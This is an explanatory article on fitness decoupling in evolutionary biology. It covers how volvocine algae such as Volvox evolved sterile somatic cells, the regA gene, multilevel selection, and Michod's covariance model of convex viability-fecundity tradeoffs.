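# Fitness Decoupling: When Members of a Collective Give Up Reproduction

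## What it means to say that members give up fitness

Fitness decoupling is a term from evolutionary biology for what can happen when independent organisms become parts of a larger one. The larger organism reproduces better, while its parts reproduce less or not at all. Two freshwater green algae show the contrast. *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* lives as a single cell. It swims with two whip-like flagella, which keep it in the sunlit water where it can photosynthesize. It reproduces by absorbing the flagella and dividing. Its relative *Volvox carteri* lives as a spherical colony. About 2,000 of the colony's cells look very much like *Chlamydomonas*, but *Group Transformation*, by Doulcier, Hammerschmidt and Bourrat, explains that these cells never lose their flagella and cannot divide. A few other cells have no flagella and produce all the new colonies.

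Natural selection spreads traits whose carriers leave more descendants than their rivals. How can it favour a swimming *Volvox* cell, which leaves none?

One influential answer is that the cell has given up its fitness and the colony has gained it. Some biologists treat this as a description of what happens in evolution, while others regard it as a misleading metaphor.

A member is a lower-level unit, such as a cell or a worker insect, that belongs to a larger group, called a collective. (The technical literature usually calls members "particles".) In an evolutionary transition in individuality, units that once reproduced independently become parts of a new reproducing individual. Genes became parts of genomes this way, single cells became parts of animals and plants, and solitary insects became parts of colonies. Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary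 Transitions in Individuality*, distinguish two routes. Unrelated organisms can come together, as aphids and the bacteria living inside them did, or the genetically identical offspring of one cell can stay together.

In *On the Reorganization of Fitness During Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, Michod and Nedelcu (2003) argue that completing a transition requires not only group living but also heritable variation in fitness among the collectives themselves. This means that collectives must differ in ways that affect their survival and reproduction, and offspring collectives must inherit those differences.

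Many transitions produce two kinds of member, germ and soma. Germ cells found the next generation, while somatic cells only keep the collective alive and working. The somatic cells of *Volvox carteri* stop dividing, but this is unusual. Human skin cells divide throughout life, though their divisions maintain a body and never start a new one. Every division of a free-living, single-celled alga is an act of reproduction, whereas in most multicellular organisms somatic cells can divide without reproducing in this sense, because their line of descendants ends with the body.

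### Fitness as a product and as a growth rate

Fitness has two basic components. Viability (v) is the chance of surviving to reproduce, and fecundity (b) is the number of offspring a survivor leaves. In the simplest models fitness is the product of the two. Take two strains of cells whose generations do not overlap:

- Strain A: v = 0.5 and b = 4, so vb = 2.0, and 100 newborns give rise to 200 in the next generation.
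- Strain B: v = 0.8 and b = 2, so vb = 1.6, and 100 newborns give rise to 160.

After ten generations, strain A has about 102,000 cells and strain B about 11,000, although B's cells survive much better. The product of survival and fecundity predicts which strain will be larger because it is the factor by which a population multiplies each generation. If either component is zero, the product is zero, so a *Volvox* somatic cell with no fecundity has a fitness of zero however well it swims.

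Counting offspring per generation is a fair way to compare fitness only if generations last equally long. Suppose one strain doubles every day and another triples every two days. The second has more offspring per generation, but over two days the first multiplies by four and the second by three. For this reason, Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, treat fitness as a long-run growth rate. They add that two growth rates are comparable only if they cover the same period and the same environment. The main objection to fitness decoupling rests on this condition.

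### The free-rider problem

A collective can do well when its members help one another, for instance by building a shared protective coat. But a member can benefit from this help without contributing.

Suppose ten cells live together, and each would leave two offspring if none of them helped. Each helper adds half an offspring to every cell's total, including its own, but helping also reduces its own total by one. When all ten help, each leaves 2 + 5 − 1 = 6. If a mutation stops one cell from helping, that cell leaves 2 + 4.5 = 6.5, and the other nine leave 2 + 4.5 − 1 = 5.5 each. The free-rider's descendants therefore make up a growing share of the collective. Once every cell is a free-rider, each leaves two offspring again.

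Michod and Nedelcu trace this incentive to defect to the fact that helping usually lowers the helper's own fitness directly, whereas the benefit depends on how many others help. Some cooperation avoids this problem because it benefits the helper directly, but in their models soma begins with the kind that reduces the helper's fitness. First, cells evolve that replicate more slowly but improve the group's survival. A change in a second gene then gives these groups two cell lineages, only one of which founds the next generation.

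Cancer is a familiar case of free-riding, in which the tumour's cells multiply faster than their healthy neighbours and endanger the body. Worker bees that lay their own eggs pose a similar threat to a hive. But collectives full of helpers tend to outlast and outbreed collectives full of free-riders, so selection among collectives can favour helping even when selection within each collective removes it. A transition depends on selection among collectives being the stronger of the two. Michod and Nedelcu argue that this requires mechanisms that restrict conflict, such as policing among members or the early separation of germ cells from the rest.

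### Two ways to score a collective

Biologists who study selection on collectives can define a collective's success in two ways. In multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), success is the number of new members the collective produces. In multilevel selection 2 (MLS2), it is the number of offspring collectives. John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler drew this distinction in 1988.

The two scores can rank the same collectives differently. In *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, Bourrat (2023) imagines one collective that produces eight members but only two offspring collectives, and another that produces six members and three offspring collectives. The first has the higher MLS1 count, while the second has the higher MLS2 count. A mutation that made members more prolific could then lower the number of offspring collectives, and the idea of fitness decoupling came from possibilities like this.

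But such a result covers only one round of reproduction. The first collective's offspring have four members each, and the second's have two. If small collectives often die young, the second collective may lose its lead a generation later.

### How the idea developed

The research began with biologist Leo Buss's 1987 book on how individuality evolved and John Maynard Smith's 1988 paper on the levels of complexity in living things. Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry widened the subject in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). They observed that after many transitions, units that could once replicate alone can replicate only as parts of a larger whole, and they asked why selection among the parts does not wreck the whole. Their list of major transitions included the genetic code and human language, which changed how information passes between generations. *Translating Research on Evolutionary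 Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* (La, Grochau‐Wright and colleagues, 2025) sets those two apart because neither produced a new kind of individual.

The idea of a transfer comes from Richard Michod and Denis Roze, who in 1999 described a transition as the passage of fitness from members to the collective. Later writers call this view fitness export. The word "decoupled" came in 2003, when Michod and Nedelcu started from a group whose fitness is the average of its members' fitnesses and wrote that as the transition proceeds, "group fitness becomes decoupled from the fitness of its lower-level components". They added that the members must "relinquish" their "claim" to individual fitness, and the quotation marks around those two words are their own. The same paper also uses "decoupling" for the separation of survival from reproduction inside a cell, and for the separation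 of cell division from reproduction. The only serious dispute is about the decoupling of group fitness from member fitness.

In his 2006 book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, the philosopher Samir Okasha combined Michod's account with the two ways of measuring a collective's fitness. He divided a transition into three stages, and a numerical example shows how they differ. In the example, a collective has ten members that leave two offspring each, 20 in all.

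In the first stage, members have begun to cooperate, and a collective's fitness is the average fitness of its members. If the 20 new members form collectives of ten, there are two offspring collectives, and the average member also left two offspring. In the second stage, the collective has a life cycle of its own, and its fitness is proportional to the members' average but no longer the same as it. If offspring collectives start with five members instead of ten, the 20 new members form four collectives, and doubling the members' output would still double the number of offspring collectives. In the third stage, the collective's fitness is no longer proportional to the members' average, so that average no longer determines the number of offspring collectives. Okasha holds that selection has by then shifted from an MLS1 process to an MLS2 process.

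*Volvox* is the standard example of the third stage. Michod assigns each of its cells a fitness of zero, because a somatic cell has no fecundity and a germ cell on its own has no viability, yet the colony has both and reproduces well. Okasha thought that requiring member fitness to fall to zero was too restrictive, but he did not offer another threshold. Living species do not always fit the stages neatly. In the alga *Gonium*, a colony of eight cells produces eight new colonies, one from each cell. The two scores agree, as in the first stage, but the colony already has a life cycle, as in the second.

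A deeper disagreement concerns what the stages describe. Okasha insists that MLS1 and MLS2 are different causal processes, each of which either occurs or does not. He accepts that whatever happens to a collective depends on its members, but it can depend on properties other than their fitness, such as how firmly they stick together. He therefore sees no mystery in how the two fitnesses can be independent.

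Bourrat (2023), in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*, replies that the two are perspectives on a single process. A collective consists only of its members, so a property that helps collectives to multiply in the long run must also help their members to multiply. He allows one kind of exception. For example, one type of collective could double its number of collectives and triple its number of members every generation, while a rival type did the reverse. The first type would always grow faster in members and the second in collectives. But the first type's collectives would have to grow by half every generation, reaching more than 3,000 times their original size after 20 generations, which no alga could do. Bourrat's argument looks right for any organism whose size has a limit, and it leaves Okasha's stages as a useful guide to which count is informative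 at each point in a transition.

### Three claims under one name

"Fitness decoupling" can refer to a measurement, a test for whether a transition has happened, or an explanation of why it happened. Evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

The measurement is the most modest of the three. A researcher scores collectives and members before and after a period of evolution, and finds that the collective score has risen while the member score has fallen. Some authors require the two scores to move in opposite directions, while others require only that the correlation between them weakens, or that collective fitness stops being proportional to the members' average. Bourrat and colleagues, among the sharpest critics of the idea, do not object to such measurements, and call them "fitness-decoupling observations" to distinguish them from any theory about their origin.

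Several research groups have gone further and used decoupling as a sign that a transition from cells to multicellular individuals has occurred. A good sign would appear in every transition and only in transitions, and decoupling may fail on both counts. It can result from measuring fitness at the two levels over different lengths of time, in which case it is weak evidence of individuality. Bourrat and colleagues also point out that it depends on tradeoffs between traits, and these tradeoffs may not exist in every transition.

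The boldest claim is that members lose fitness, the collective receives it, and this transfer causes the collective to become an individual. Michod and Nedelcu wrote that only cooperation transfers fitness between levels, through its costs to members and benefits to the group. This language is still in use. Wilmsen and Kost write that after a transition, fitness no longer belongs to the lower-level units and "has been exported to the higher-level unit".

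The claim that members transfer fitness to the collective is hard to defend if taken literally, because a growth rate is not a substance that can leave one thing and enter another. More loosely, "transfer" can be shorthand for the spread of traits that harm members and benefit the collective. Such traits certainly do spread, but Bourrat and colleagues argue that the harm plays no causal role. In their model, a trait spreads because of its effect on growth over the whole life cycle, both inside collectives and between them, and any fall in how well a member would do alone is a side effect. The two views differ over traits that improve the collective without harming its members, which could in principle occur. If fitness transfer drives transitions, such a trait should contribute little to one. On the critics' account, it would spread just as readily as a trait that harms members.

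## Volvocine green algae: how swimming cells lost the ability to divide

*Chlamydomonas* and *Volvox* belong to the volvocine algae, a group of about 50 freshwater species whose bodies range from one cell to about 50,000. Some species have no somatic cells, while in the largest ones nearly every cell is somatic. Michod and his colleagues have based much of their account of fitness export on this group. It offers evidence about both why a large colony benefits from cells that never reproduce and what genetic change stops those cells from reproducing.

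### Why a cell stops swimming to divide

Each flagellum grows from a small structure called a basal body. During cell division, the basal bodies also act as centrioles, which help organize the dividing cell. Some green algae have no cell wall and can swim while they divide, because their basal bodies can move into position with the flagella still attached. In volvocine algae, a rigid cell wall prevents that movement, so the basal bodies must first separate from the flagella. Biologists call this the flagellation constraint. The University of Cambridge describes a related conflict over materials, because flagella contain the same protein building blocks as the structures that pull chromosomes apart.

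The constraint does allow a short overlap between swimming and division. Solari, Kessler and Michod (2006), in *A Hydrodynamics Approach to the Evolution of Multicellularity*, cite earlier work by Vassiliki Koufopanou, who argued that a flagellum can keep beating for up to five cell divisions after it loses its basal body. Most volvocine cells grow to many times their original size and then divide several times in quick succession, without growing in between. Five divisions turn one cell into 32, so a cell that must produce a larger colony will stop swimming before it finishes dividing.

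In *Chlamydomonas*, the same cell deals with this conflict by swimming and dividing at different times, while in *Volvox carteri* different cells do the two tasks. Matt and Umen (2017), in *Cell-Type Transcriptomes of the Multicellular Green Alga Volvox carteri*, found that many genes that switch on and off with the time of day in *Chlamydomonas*, including those for flagellar proteins, differ in activity between the two cell types in *Volvox*.

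When these algae stop swimming, they sink away from the light they need, because they are denser than water. The difference is small, about 0.3% for a *Volvox* colony according to *Squirmers with swirl*, but the algae live in still puddles and lakes where no current holds them up. They may also need nutrients from deeper water. *Volvox* colonies sometimes travel several metres up or down at night, presumably in search of phosphorus.

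### From one cell to thousands

The simplest colonies, such as *Tetrabaena*, have four cells arranged like a four-leaf clover. *Gonium* forms a flat or slightly curved plate, and the larger colonies are spheres. In *Gonium* and *Eudorina*, every cell normally swims first and reproduces later. *Pleodorina* has a group of small cells, usually at the front of the colony, that only swim, while its other cells swim first and reproduce later. In *Volvox carteri*, the reproductive cells never swim. The cell counts below for individual species are averages that Solari, Kessler and Michod recorded in laboratory colonies.

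| Genus | Usual number of cells | Species counted | Reproductive cells | Somatic cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chlamydomonas* | 1 | *C. reinhardtii* | 1 | 0 |
| *Gonium* | 8–32 | *G. pectorale* | 9 | 0 |
| *Eudorina* | 16–64 | *E. elegans* | 21 | 0 |
| *Pleodorina* | 32–128 | *P. californica* | 55 | 40 |
| *Volvox* | 500–50,000 | *V. carteri* | 12 | 2,190 |

A *V. carteri* colony starts as a single germ cell, which grows to as much as 1,000 times the volume of a somatic cell before it divides. *The Genetics of Fitness Reorganization during the Transition to Multicellularity* (Grochau-Wright, Nedelcu and Michod, 2023) describes how the embryo then develops. Five equal divisions produce 32 cells. In the sixth round, the 16 cells in the front half divide unequally, each giving one large cell and one small one. The large cells divide unequally twice more and then stop, while the small cells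 continue dividing. When division ends, the embryo has about 2,000 cells, up to 16 of them large. Its flagella point inwards until it turns itself inside out.

Each cell takes on its final role only after this. Cells less than 8 micrometres (0.008 millimetres) across become somatic, and larger ones become germ cells. Size alone determines a cell's role in *V. carteri*, though not in every species of *Volvox*. The small cells settle into a single layer at the surface of the sphere, with the germ cells just beneath them. *Molecular and cellular dynamics of early embryonic cell divisions in Volvox carteri* reports that jelly-like material between the cells makes up as much as 99% of the colony's volume.

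### Why large colonies sink without dedicated swimmers

The flagellation constraint explains why a dividing cell stops swimming. Solari, Kessler and Michod showed that a large colony would have trouble staying afloat even without it. Their model gives a colony's upward speed as

V = (Nqf − gΔM) / 6πηR

Here N is the number of cells, q the proportion with flagella, and f the average upward force from each flagellated cell. ΔM is the colony's mass minus the mass of the water it displaces, and g is gravitational acceleration, so gΔM is the colony's weight in water. The denominator is drag, which depends on the water's viscosity (η) and the colony's radius (R). Drag can slow a colony but cannot make it sink, which happens only when its weight in water exceeds the total upward force of its flagella.

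Weight becomes a problem before division, because a cell that will divide into 64 must first grow about 64-fold. The researchers' measurements of *Chlamydomonas* imply that a newly formed cell can lift about 29 times its own weight in water. If flagellar force stayed constant, a colony of 16 identical cells could therefore stay afloat until it divided, but a colony of 64 could not.

Somatic cells stay small, so they can use nearly all their force to lift the other cells. By the same calculation, about 56% of the cells in a 64-cell colony must be somatic. In a colony of 2,000 cells, the share rises to almost 99%, which allows at most about 28 germ cells, and *V. carteri* has fewer.

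These figures are rough. By the formula, a *Pleodorina* colony of 95 cells would need about 67 somatic cells, but real colonies had about 40. One likely reason is that the swimming force per cell varies. To measure it, the team filmed nine species and several mutants swimming upwards in the dark, removed their flagella with a weak acid, and filmed them sinking. The sinking speed gave each colony's weight in water, and the two speeds together gave its swimming force. As a cell grew, its force rose roughly in proportion to its radius, which helps small colonies manage with fewer swimmers. But the force per cell fell by about 14% with each doubling in a species' cell number, which increases the need for soma in large colonies.

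Somatic cells keep a *V. carteri* colony swimming while its germ cells grow, but the experiments also showed that the colony can no longer swim once it contains fully formed daughter colonies. The calculations confirmed that it is too heavy by then. The daughters can shorten the risky period before they hatch. When the researchers kept colonies at this stage in the dark for five hours, most of the daughters hatched early.

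Somatic cells also help feed the germ cells. Solari, Ganguly and colleagues (2006), in *Multicellularity and the functional interdependence of motility and molecular transport*, removed the flagella from *V. carteri* colonies and used a drug to stop them from growing back. In normal colonies, germ cells widened by about 13 micrometres in seven hours. In still water, germ cells in the colonies without flagella grew about 4 micrometres less, after accounting for a small effect of the drug. Bubbling air through the water eliminated this difference. The beating flagella evidently stir the water and bring in nutrients faster than diffusion could.

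Larger germ cells produce daughter colonies with more cells, including more germ cells. The usual description of a colony, in which somatic cells supply viability and germ cells supply fecundity, is therefore a simplification, since somatic cells contribute to both.

### The gene that keeps somatic cells from reproducing

The gene *regA* prevents somatic cells in *V. carteri* from dividing. Every cell in the colony carries the gene, but only the small somatic cells switch it on, shortly after the embryo turns inside out. Its protein is in the nucleus and appears to turn down other genes that the cell needs to grow. Without growing, a cell cannot reach the size at which it would divide.

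Biologists are still uncertain which genes the protein turns down. The long-standing hypothesis is that it suppresses genes for the chloroplast, where photosynthesis takes place. But Matt and Umen found that photosynthesis genes were highly active in both cell types, and only about twice as active in germ cells as in somatic cells. They proposed that both types photosynthesize, but that germ cells build up starch and fats while somatic cells break them down to make the material between the cells. It is also unclear how a cell's small size switches *regA* on.

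When the *regA* gene fails, somatic cells develop normally at first and swim, but then lose their flagella, grow and reproduce. Geneticists have traced every mutant of this kind to *regA*. In the mutant colonies that Solari, Kessler and Michod studied, every cell eventually contributed to the next generation, and most of the offspring came from former somatic cells. Because these cells are small when they start to reproduce, they produce small colonies. The mutant colonies averaged 243 cells, compared with about 2,200 in normal colonies grown under the brighter of two light settings.

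A *regA* mutation thus turns a helper into something like the free-rider described earlier, because the cell regains the ability to reproduce and the colony loses a swimmer. *The Evolutionary Origin of an Altruistic Gene* (Nedelcu and Michod, 2006) argues that this harms the colony's survival and reproduction. Its evidence is that such mutations arise often, yet nobody has found an established population of the mutants in nature. This evidence is indirect because it does not measure how mutants and normal colonies compete in a pond, but it fits the finding that colonies without enough swimmers sink.

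The mutation may also harm the mutant cells themselves. Grochau-Wright and colleagues review experiments in which heat killed *regA* mutant cells but left normal somatic cells unharmed. The working gene therefore seems to protect somatic cells as well as prevent them from reproducing. This may make the division of labour more stable, because a somatic cell that regains the ability to reproduce also becomes easier to kill.

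### A stress response that became permanent

Nedelcu and Michod proposed that the gene that keeps *Volvox* somatic cells from reproducing originally stopped a single-celled ancestor from reproducing only temporarily. When light or nutrients run short, a cell that pauses its growth can survive and reproduce later. They suggested that evolution reused such a gene in *Volvox*, a process known as co-option, by changing what switches it on. In somatic cells, the colony's development now triggers the gene instead of the environment, and the pause is permanent, while other cells do the reproducing.

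To test the idea, they searched the *Chlamydomonas* genome and found at least five sequences that resembled *regA*. They predicted that the closest relative would become active when a cell needed to cut back on photosynthesis. *Chlamydomonas* can live in the dark if it has acetate to feed on, so they grew it that way for three days. The gene switched on, and a gene for a light-harvesting protein became less active. This matched their prediction but did not show that the gene affects survival or reproduction.

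A later experiment with a mutant supplied that evidence. Grochau-Wright and colleagues report that *Chlamydomonas* lacking a working copy of this gene, now called *RLS1*, kept reproducing when they ran short of phosphate. Their population grew larger than that of normal cells, but they survived less well over a longer period. The gene therefore trades immediate reproduction for later survival, as the hypothesis requires.

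*V. carteri* has its own version of *RLS1*, called *rlsD*. In *Functional analysis of regA paralog rlsD in Volvox carteri* (2024), Jiménez-Marín, Ortega-Escalante and colleagues found that reducing its activity was lethal, while increasing it made germ cells grow much less. The increase also changed the activity of about a quarter of all genes, generally towards the pattern typical of somatic cells. In normal colonies, darkness switched on *rlsD*, much as it does *RLS1* in *Chlamydomonas*. Most likely, an ancestral gene for slowing growth under stress was duplicated several times, and one of the copies became *regA*. *regA* has kept some of the old response, since light after a long dark period can still activate it in a *V. carteri* mutant without distinct cell types.

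An experiment on *Eudorina elegans* suggests what an intermediate stage might have looked like. Biologists had classed this species as having only one type of cell. Davison, Nedelcu and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity and the evolution of group-level regulation of cellular differentiation*, put colonies on ice for two hours. Afterwards, 51% contained small soma-like cells, compared with 9% of untreated colonies. These cells were alive, had flagella, did not reproduce and were about the same size as *V. carteri* somatic cells. Some cells removed from their colonies before chilling responded the same way, so the response does not depend on contact with neighbours.

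The offspring of the chilled colonies were never chilled themselves, yet 57% of them also contained somatic-like cells, compared with 19% of the offspring of untreated colonies. The difference had disappeared by the third generation, which rules out a lasting mutation. Davison and colleagues conclude that the colony's development, rather than each cell's reaction to cold, produced the somatic-like cells in the second generation. That is plausible, but each of these offspring grew from a single chilled cell, which may have passed some after-effect of the cold to its descendants. Nobody yet knows whether *regA* plays a part.

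The genetic evidence supports the claim that a temporary block on reproduction, which once helped the cell that used it, became permanent in some of a colony's cells. Grochau-Wright and colleagues describe the specialization of germ and soma more broadly, as a transfer of fitness from the cell to the organism, but the evidence does not depend on that description.

### What living species reveal about the past

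The species in the series from *Chlamydomonas* to *Volvox* are all alive today, so the series is not a historical sequence. *Gonium* is a relative of *Volvox*, not its ancestor, and both lineages have been evolving for the same length of time since they separated.

The family tree is also less orderly than the series suggests. In *Phylotranscriptomics points to multiple independent origins of multicellularity and cellular differentiation*, Lindsey, Rosenzweig and Herron (2021) compared 40 genes across the group and concluded that multicellularity had evolved at least twice. They found that the closest relative of the four-celled colonies is a single-celled alga, and that specialized cells had evolved between four and six times. Species in the genus *Volvox* belong to several branches of the tree, which separately evolved large colonies with the same general design.

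In a larger analysis of 263 genes, *Fossil-calibrated molecular clock data enable reconstruction of steps leading to differentiated multicellularity*, Lindsey, Knoll and colleagues (2024) found that soma had evolved five times and specialized germ cells three times, and that each had been lost once. The loss of soma happened in a branch of *Eudorina*, so an alga without somatic cells may descend from one that had them, though *E. elegans*, the species in the cold experiment, probably does not. The researchers estimated that the last common ancestor of all the colonial species lived about 298 million years ago, but the group has no reliable fossils, and one of the four statistical models they tried gave dates about 130 million years younger.

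The series is still a useful guide to the order of events. In 2005 the biologist David Kirk proposed 12 steps that could lead from something like *Chlamydomonas* to *V. carteri*, including a fixed number of cells, an embryo that turns inside out, and sterile body cells. The 2024 analysis found that these traits evolved in roughly the order he suggested, although some lineages acquired only a few of them and others lost some.

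The explanations based on *regA* and on sinking may not apply to every origin of soma. Every species examined so far in the family that includes *Eudorina*, *Pleodorina* and *Volvox* has *regA*, even those without soma, where its function is unknown. The gene may have taken on its role in making soma once, several times, or only in the line leading to *V. carteri*. *Astrephomene*, a colonial alga outside that family, evolved soma without *regA*, according to *Genome sequencing of the multicellular alga Astrephomene provides insights into convergent evolution* (2021). Its colonies of 32 or 64 cells have only two to four somatic cells, which seem too few to keep the rest afloat. The five origins of soma are also not independent tests of why soma evolves, because they all occurred in closely related algae that had inherited the same conflict between swimming and dividing.

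## When specialization pays: the covariance effect and convex tradeoffs

The cells of *Chlamydomonas* and *Gonium* handle the conflict between swimming and dividing by doing the two in turn, so the conflict alone doesn't explain why some cells give up dividing permanently. Michod and his colleagues developed a mathematical model of when a collective does better with two kinds of specialist than with cells that do both jobs. The answer depends on the shape of the tradeoff between a cell's viability and its fecundity. The model has also become a central argument for fitness export, because when specialization is favored, the fitness of the collective rises while the average fitness of its cells falls almost to zero.

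### Five assumptions

Doulcier and colleagues break the model down into five assumptions:

1. The fitness of a cell or a collective is its viability multiplied by its fecundity.
2. The viability and fecundity of a collective are the sums or averages of its cells' contributions.
3. A cell with more viability has less fecundity, and the reverse.
4. Each cell has whatever traits contribute most to the collective's fitness, within the limits of the tradeoff.
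5. In large collectives the tradeoff is convex, because a cell must pay a high initial cost before it can reproduce at all.

The argument depends largely on the second assumption. Write v and b for one cell's viability and fecundity, and V and B for the averages across the collective. The collective's fitness is then W = VB. Michod (2006), in *The group covariance effect and fitness trade-offs during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, argues that multiplying v by b for each cell and averaging the results would misrepresent the algae. The flagella of all the cells carry the colony together before any cell divides. A cell that swims well therefore helps its neighbours survive, even if it has no offspring of its own.

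"Cell fitness" in this model means the product of the cell's own v and b, which is roughly how well the cell would do without its neighbours.

### The covariance effect

The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. By definition it equals the average of their products minus the product of their averages:

Cov(v, b) = (average of vb) − VB

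The average of vb is the average cell fitness. Rearranging the equation gives Michod's main result:

W = VB = (average cell fitness) − Cov(v, b)

When cells with high viability have low fecundity, the covariance is negative. Subtracting it makes W larger than the average cell fitness, and the difference is the covariance effect.

Suppose fecundity, b, can range from 0 to 1 and viability is v = exp(−4b). Viability then falls from 1 in a cell that invests nothing in reproduction to 0.018 in a cell with the highest possible fecundity. A cell living alone does best at b = 0.25, where its fitness is 0.092. A collective of six such cells would also have a fitness of 0.092, because fecundity and viability don't covary among identical cells.

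Now replace them with three pure germ cells (b = 1) and three pure somatic cells (b = 0):

- Average fecundity: B = 0.5
- Average viability: V = (1 + 0.018) / 2 = 0.509
- Fitness of the collective: W = 0.5 × 0.509 = 0.255
- Average cell fitness: (0.018 + 0) / 2 = 0.009
- Covariance: −0.245

The collective is almost three times as fit as before, although the average fitness of its cells has fallen by about 90%. Each kind of specialist is less fit than a generalist living alone, so Michod counts both germ and somatic cells as altruists.

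Complete specialization can evolve gradually, because selection among collectives can favour even a slight difference between cells. If three of the six cells have b = 0.15 and the other three have b = 0.35, the fitness of the collective rises from 0.092 to 0.099, while the average cell fitness falls from 0.092 to 0.084.

In the model, a cell with a fitness of zero can also be the most useful one to add. Doulcier and colleagues split a new cell's contribution into three parts: its fecundity multiplied by the viability of the others, its viability multiplied by the fecundity of the others, and its own fitness. A collective of three germ cells and two somatic cells has a fitness of 6.16, using sums instead of averages to make the effect of an extra cell easy to see. Adding a generalist with b = 0.25 raises the collective's fitness to 7.87, a germ cell raises it to 8.29, and a somatic cell raises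 it to 9.16. The somatic cell adds the most, despite having no fitness of its own, because its viability multiplies the fecundity of all three germ cells.

### Why the shape of the tradeoff decides the matter

A large covariance effect does not guarantee that specialization increases a collective's fitness. For three tradeoffs, the table compares the best possible collective of identical generalists with a collective that is half germ and half soma.

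| Tradeoff | Shape | Fitness of generalist collective | Fitness of specialist collective | Average cell fitness among specialists | Covariance among specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = exp(−4b) | Convex | 0.092 | 0.255 | 0.009 | −0.245 |
| v = 1 − b | Straight | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| v = 1 − b² | Concave | 0.385 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The covariance effect is slightly larger for the straight and concave tradeoffs than for the convex one. Yet specialists only tie with generalists under the straight tradeoff and clearly lose under the concave one. The equation relates a collective's fitness to that of its own members, but selection depends on how the collective fares against other collectives.

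Replacing one germ cell and one somatic cell with two cells that each have b = 0.5 leaves average fecundity unchanged, so only viability can make a difference. With the convex tradeoff, the two specialists have an average viability of 0.509, while the half-and-half cells have 0.135. With the straight one, both pairs average 0.5. With the concave one, the specialists average 0.5 and the half-and-half cells have 0.75. The half-and-half cells do worse than the specialists under the convex tradeoff because its curve lies below the straight line between its ends, and better under the concave one because its curve lies above that line.

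The straight tradeoff is also a problem for the idea of fitness export. The cells in the specialist collective have all lost their fitness, but the collective is no fitter than one made up of generalists with a fitness of 0.25 each. If a collective gained whatever its members gave up, this one should be considerably fitter. In the convex case, the collective benefits because it gets more viability for the same fecundity.

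### Michod's simulation

Michod simulated 10,000 cells living in groups of six. Each cell's viability v depended on its fecundity b through the tradeoff v = exp(−4b), and fecundities were initially spread evenly between 0 and 1. In each generation, the program formed new groups by drawing cells at random, with cells from fitter groups more likely to be drawn. After 100 generations, the cells had specialized completely in either survival or reproduction. Average group fitness had risen, while average cell fitness had dropped close to zero. Other starting distributions led to almost the same result. Cells that lived alone never specialized and settled at b = 0.25.

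Michod says the lone cell's fitness of 0.092 is about half of what groups can reach by specializing, but it is closer to a third of that maximum, 0.255. The difference probably arises because groups form at random. If half of all cells are germ, one in 32 random groups of six contains only one type of cell, and many others are unbalanced. The average fitness of randomly formed groups is about 0.21.

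Random grouping also explains why cells in groups ended up with the same fecundity as cells living alone when the tradeoff was straight or concave. With a straight tradeoff, a perfectly balanced group of specialists ties with a group of generalists at 0.25, but randomly formed groups of specialists average only about 0.21.

The simulation leaves out the free-rider problem. A cell's chance of entering the next generation depends on the fitness of its group, so a germ cell has no advantage over a somatic cell in the same group. This is a reasonable simplification for volvocine algae, whose colonies are clones. Michod, Viossat and colleagues (2006) add in *Life-history evolution and the origin of multicellularity* that cooperation is easier to maintain when the parent cell controls the roles of its offspring, as it does in *V. carteri*. But close kinship is not enough to explain soma, because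 the cells of a *Gonium* colony are also clones and none of them is sterile.

### Why the tradeoff might become convex as colonies grow

Michod and colleagues predict that the tradeoff is concave in single-celled algae and becomes more convex as colonies get larger. They reason that a cell must grow a lot before it can produce a large colony, so a small investment in reproduction lowers its viability without yielding any offspring.

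Specialists and generalists are equally fit under the straight tradeoff, v = 1 − b, but specialists do better if reproduction requires even a modest initial effort. If a cell must spend the first 30% of its effort before it gains any fecundity, the tradeoff for reproducing cells becomes v = 0.7(1 − b). A somatic cell avoids this initial effort and keeps a viability of 1. The best generalist still has b = 0.5, but its viability is now 0.35 and its fitness is 0.175. A collective of half germ and half soma still has a fitness of 0.25. The more initial effort reproduction requires, the greater the advantage of specialists.

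This fits the observation that larger volvocine colonies typically have soma, but the model was built with those algae in mind, so the match is not an independent test. Such a test would have to measure the tradeoff curve, and Doulcier and colleagues point out that it is hard to show that a tradeoff exists, let alone measure its shape. Tradeoffs can also change as organisms evolve. In the single-celled *Barbulanympha*, for example, the structure that organizes the flagella can take part in movement and cell division at the same time.

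Bernardes, John and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity*, tried to measure the curve in *Chlamydomonas*. They grew ten strains for about 500 generations, with and without rotifers, tiny animals that eat algae. Of the 97 clones they isolated from populations that had evolved with rotifers, 49 grew as clumps of cells, compared with 15 of the 112 from populations that had evolved without them. For each clone, they measured how fast it grew and how fast rotifers multiplied when they fed on it. Slow rotifer growth meant that the algae survived well. Clumps survived better than single cells but grew more slowly, and the fitted curve between reproduction and survival was convex.

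This supports the model less than it first appears to. Each point on the curve represents a different clone, but the model is about the choices open to cells within one collective. The curve for single-celled clones was also convex, although Michod and colleagues expected a concave one. Bernardes and colleagues fitted a power law, y = ax^b, where b is the exponent, not fecundity, and tested whether the exponent differed from zero. Any power law that slopes downwards is convex, so this fit could not have revealed a concave tradeoff. They also did not test whether the clumps benefited from a covariance effect.

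Cooper, Frost and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, propose a more direct experiment for microbes that already divide labour. Researchers would grow helper cells and reproductive cells together, and set the helpers' contribution and the reproductive cells' output to at least three levels each. If each further step towards specialization raised the group's fitness by more than the last, the returns would be accelerating, as the convex model requires.

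### What the model leaves out

Adding up the cells' contributions is a fair approximation for flagella in a small colony, where each one provides some extra force. It is less convincing elsewhere. For example, it implies that an increase in any cell's fecundity always raises the collective's fecundity, but Doulcier and colleagues suggest that cells dividing very fast might disrupt the process that produces new collectives. Michod accepts that contributions may not add up, but argues that the covariance effect doesn't require them to. It requires only that one cell's high viability make up for another's low viability. That defence seems right for the general idea, though not for the exact equation.

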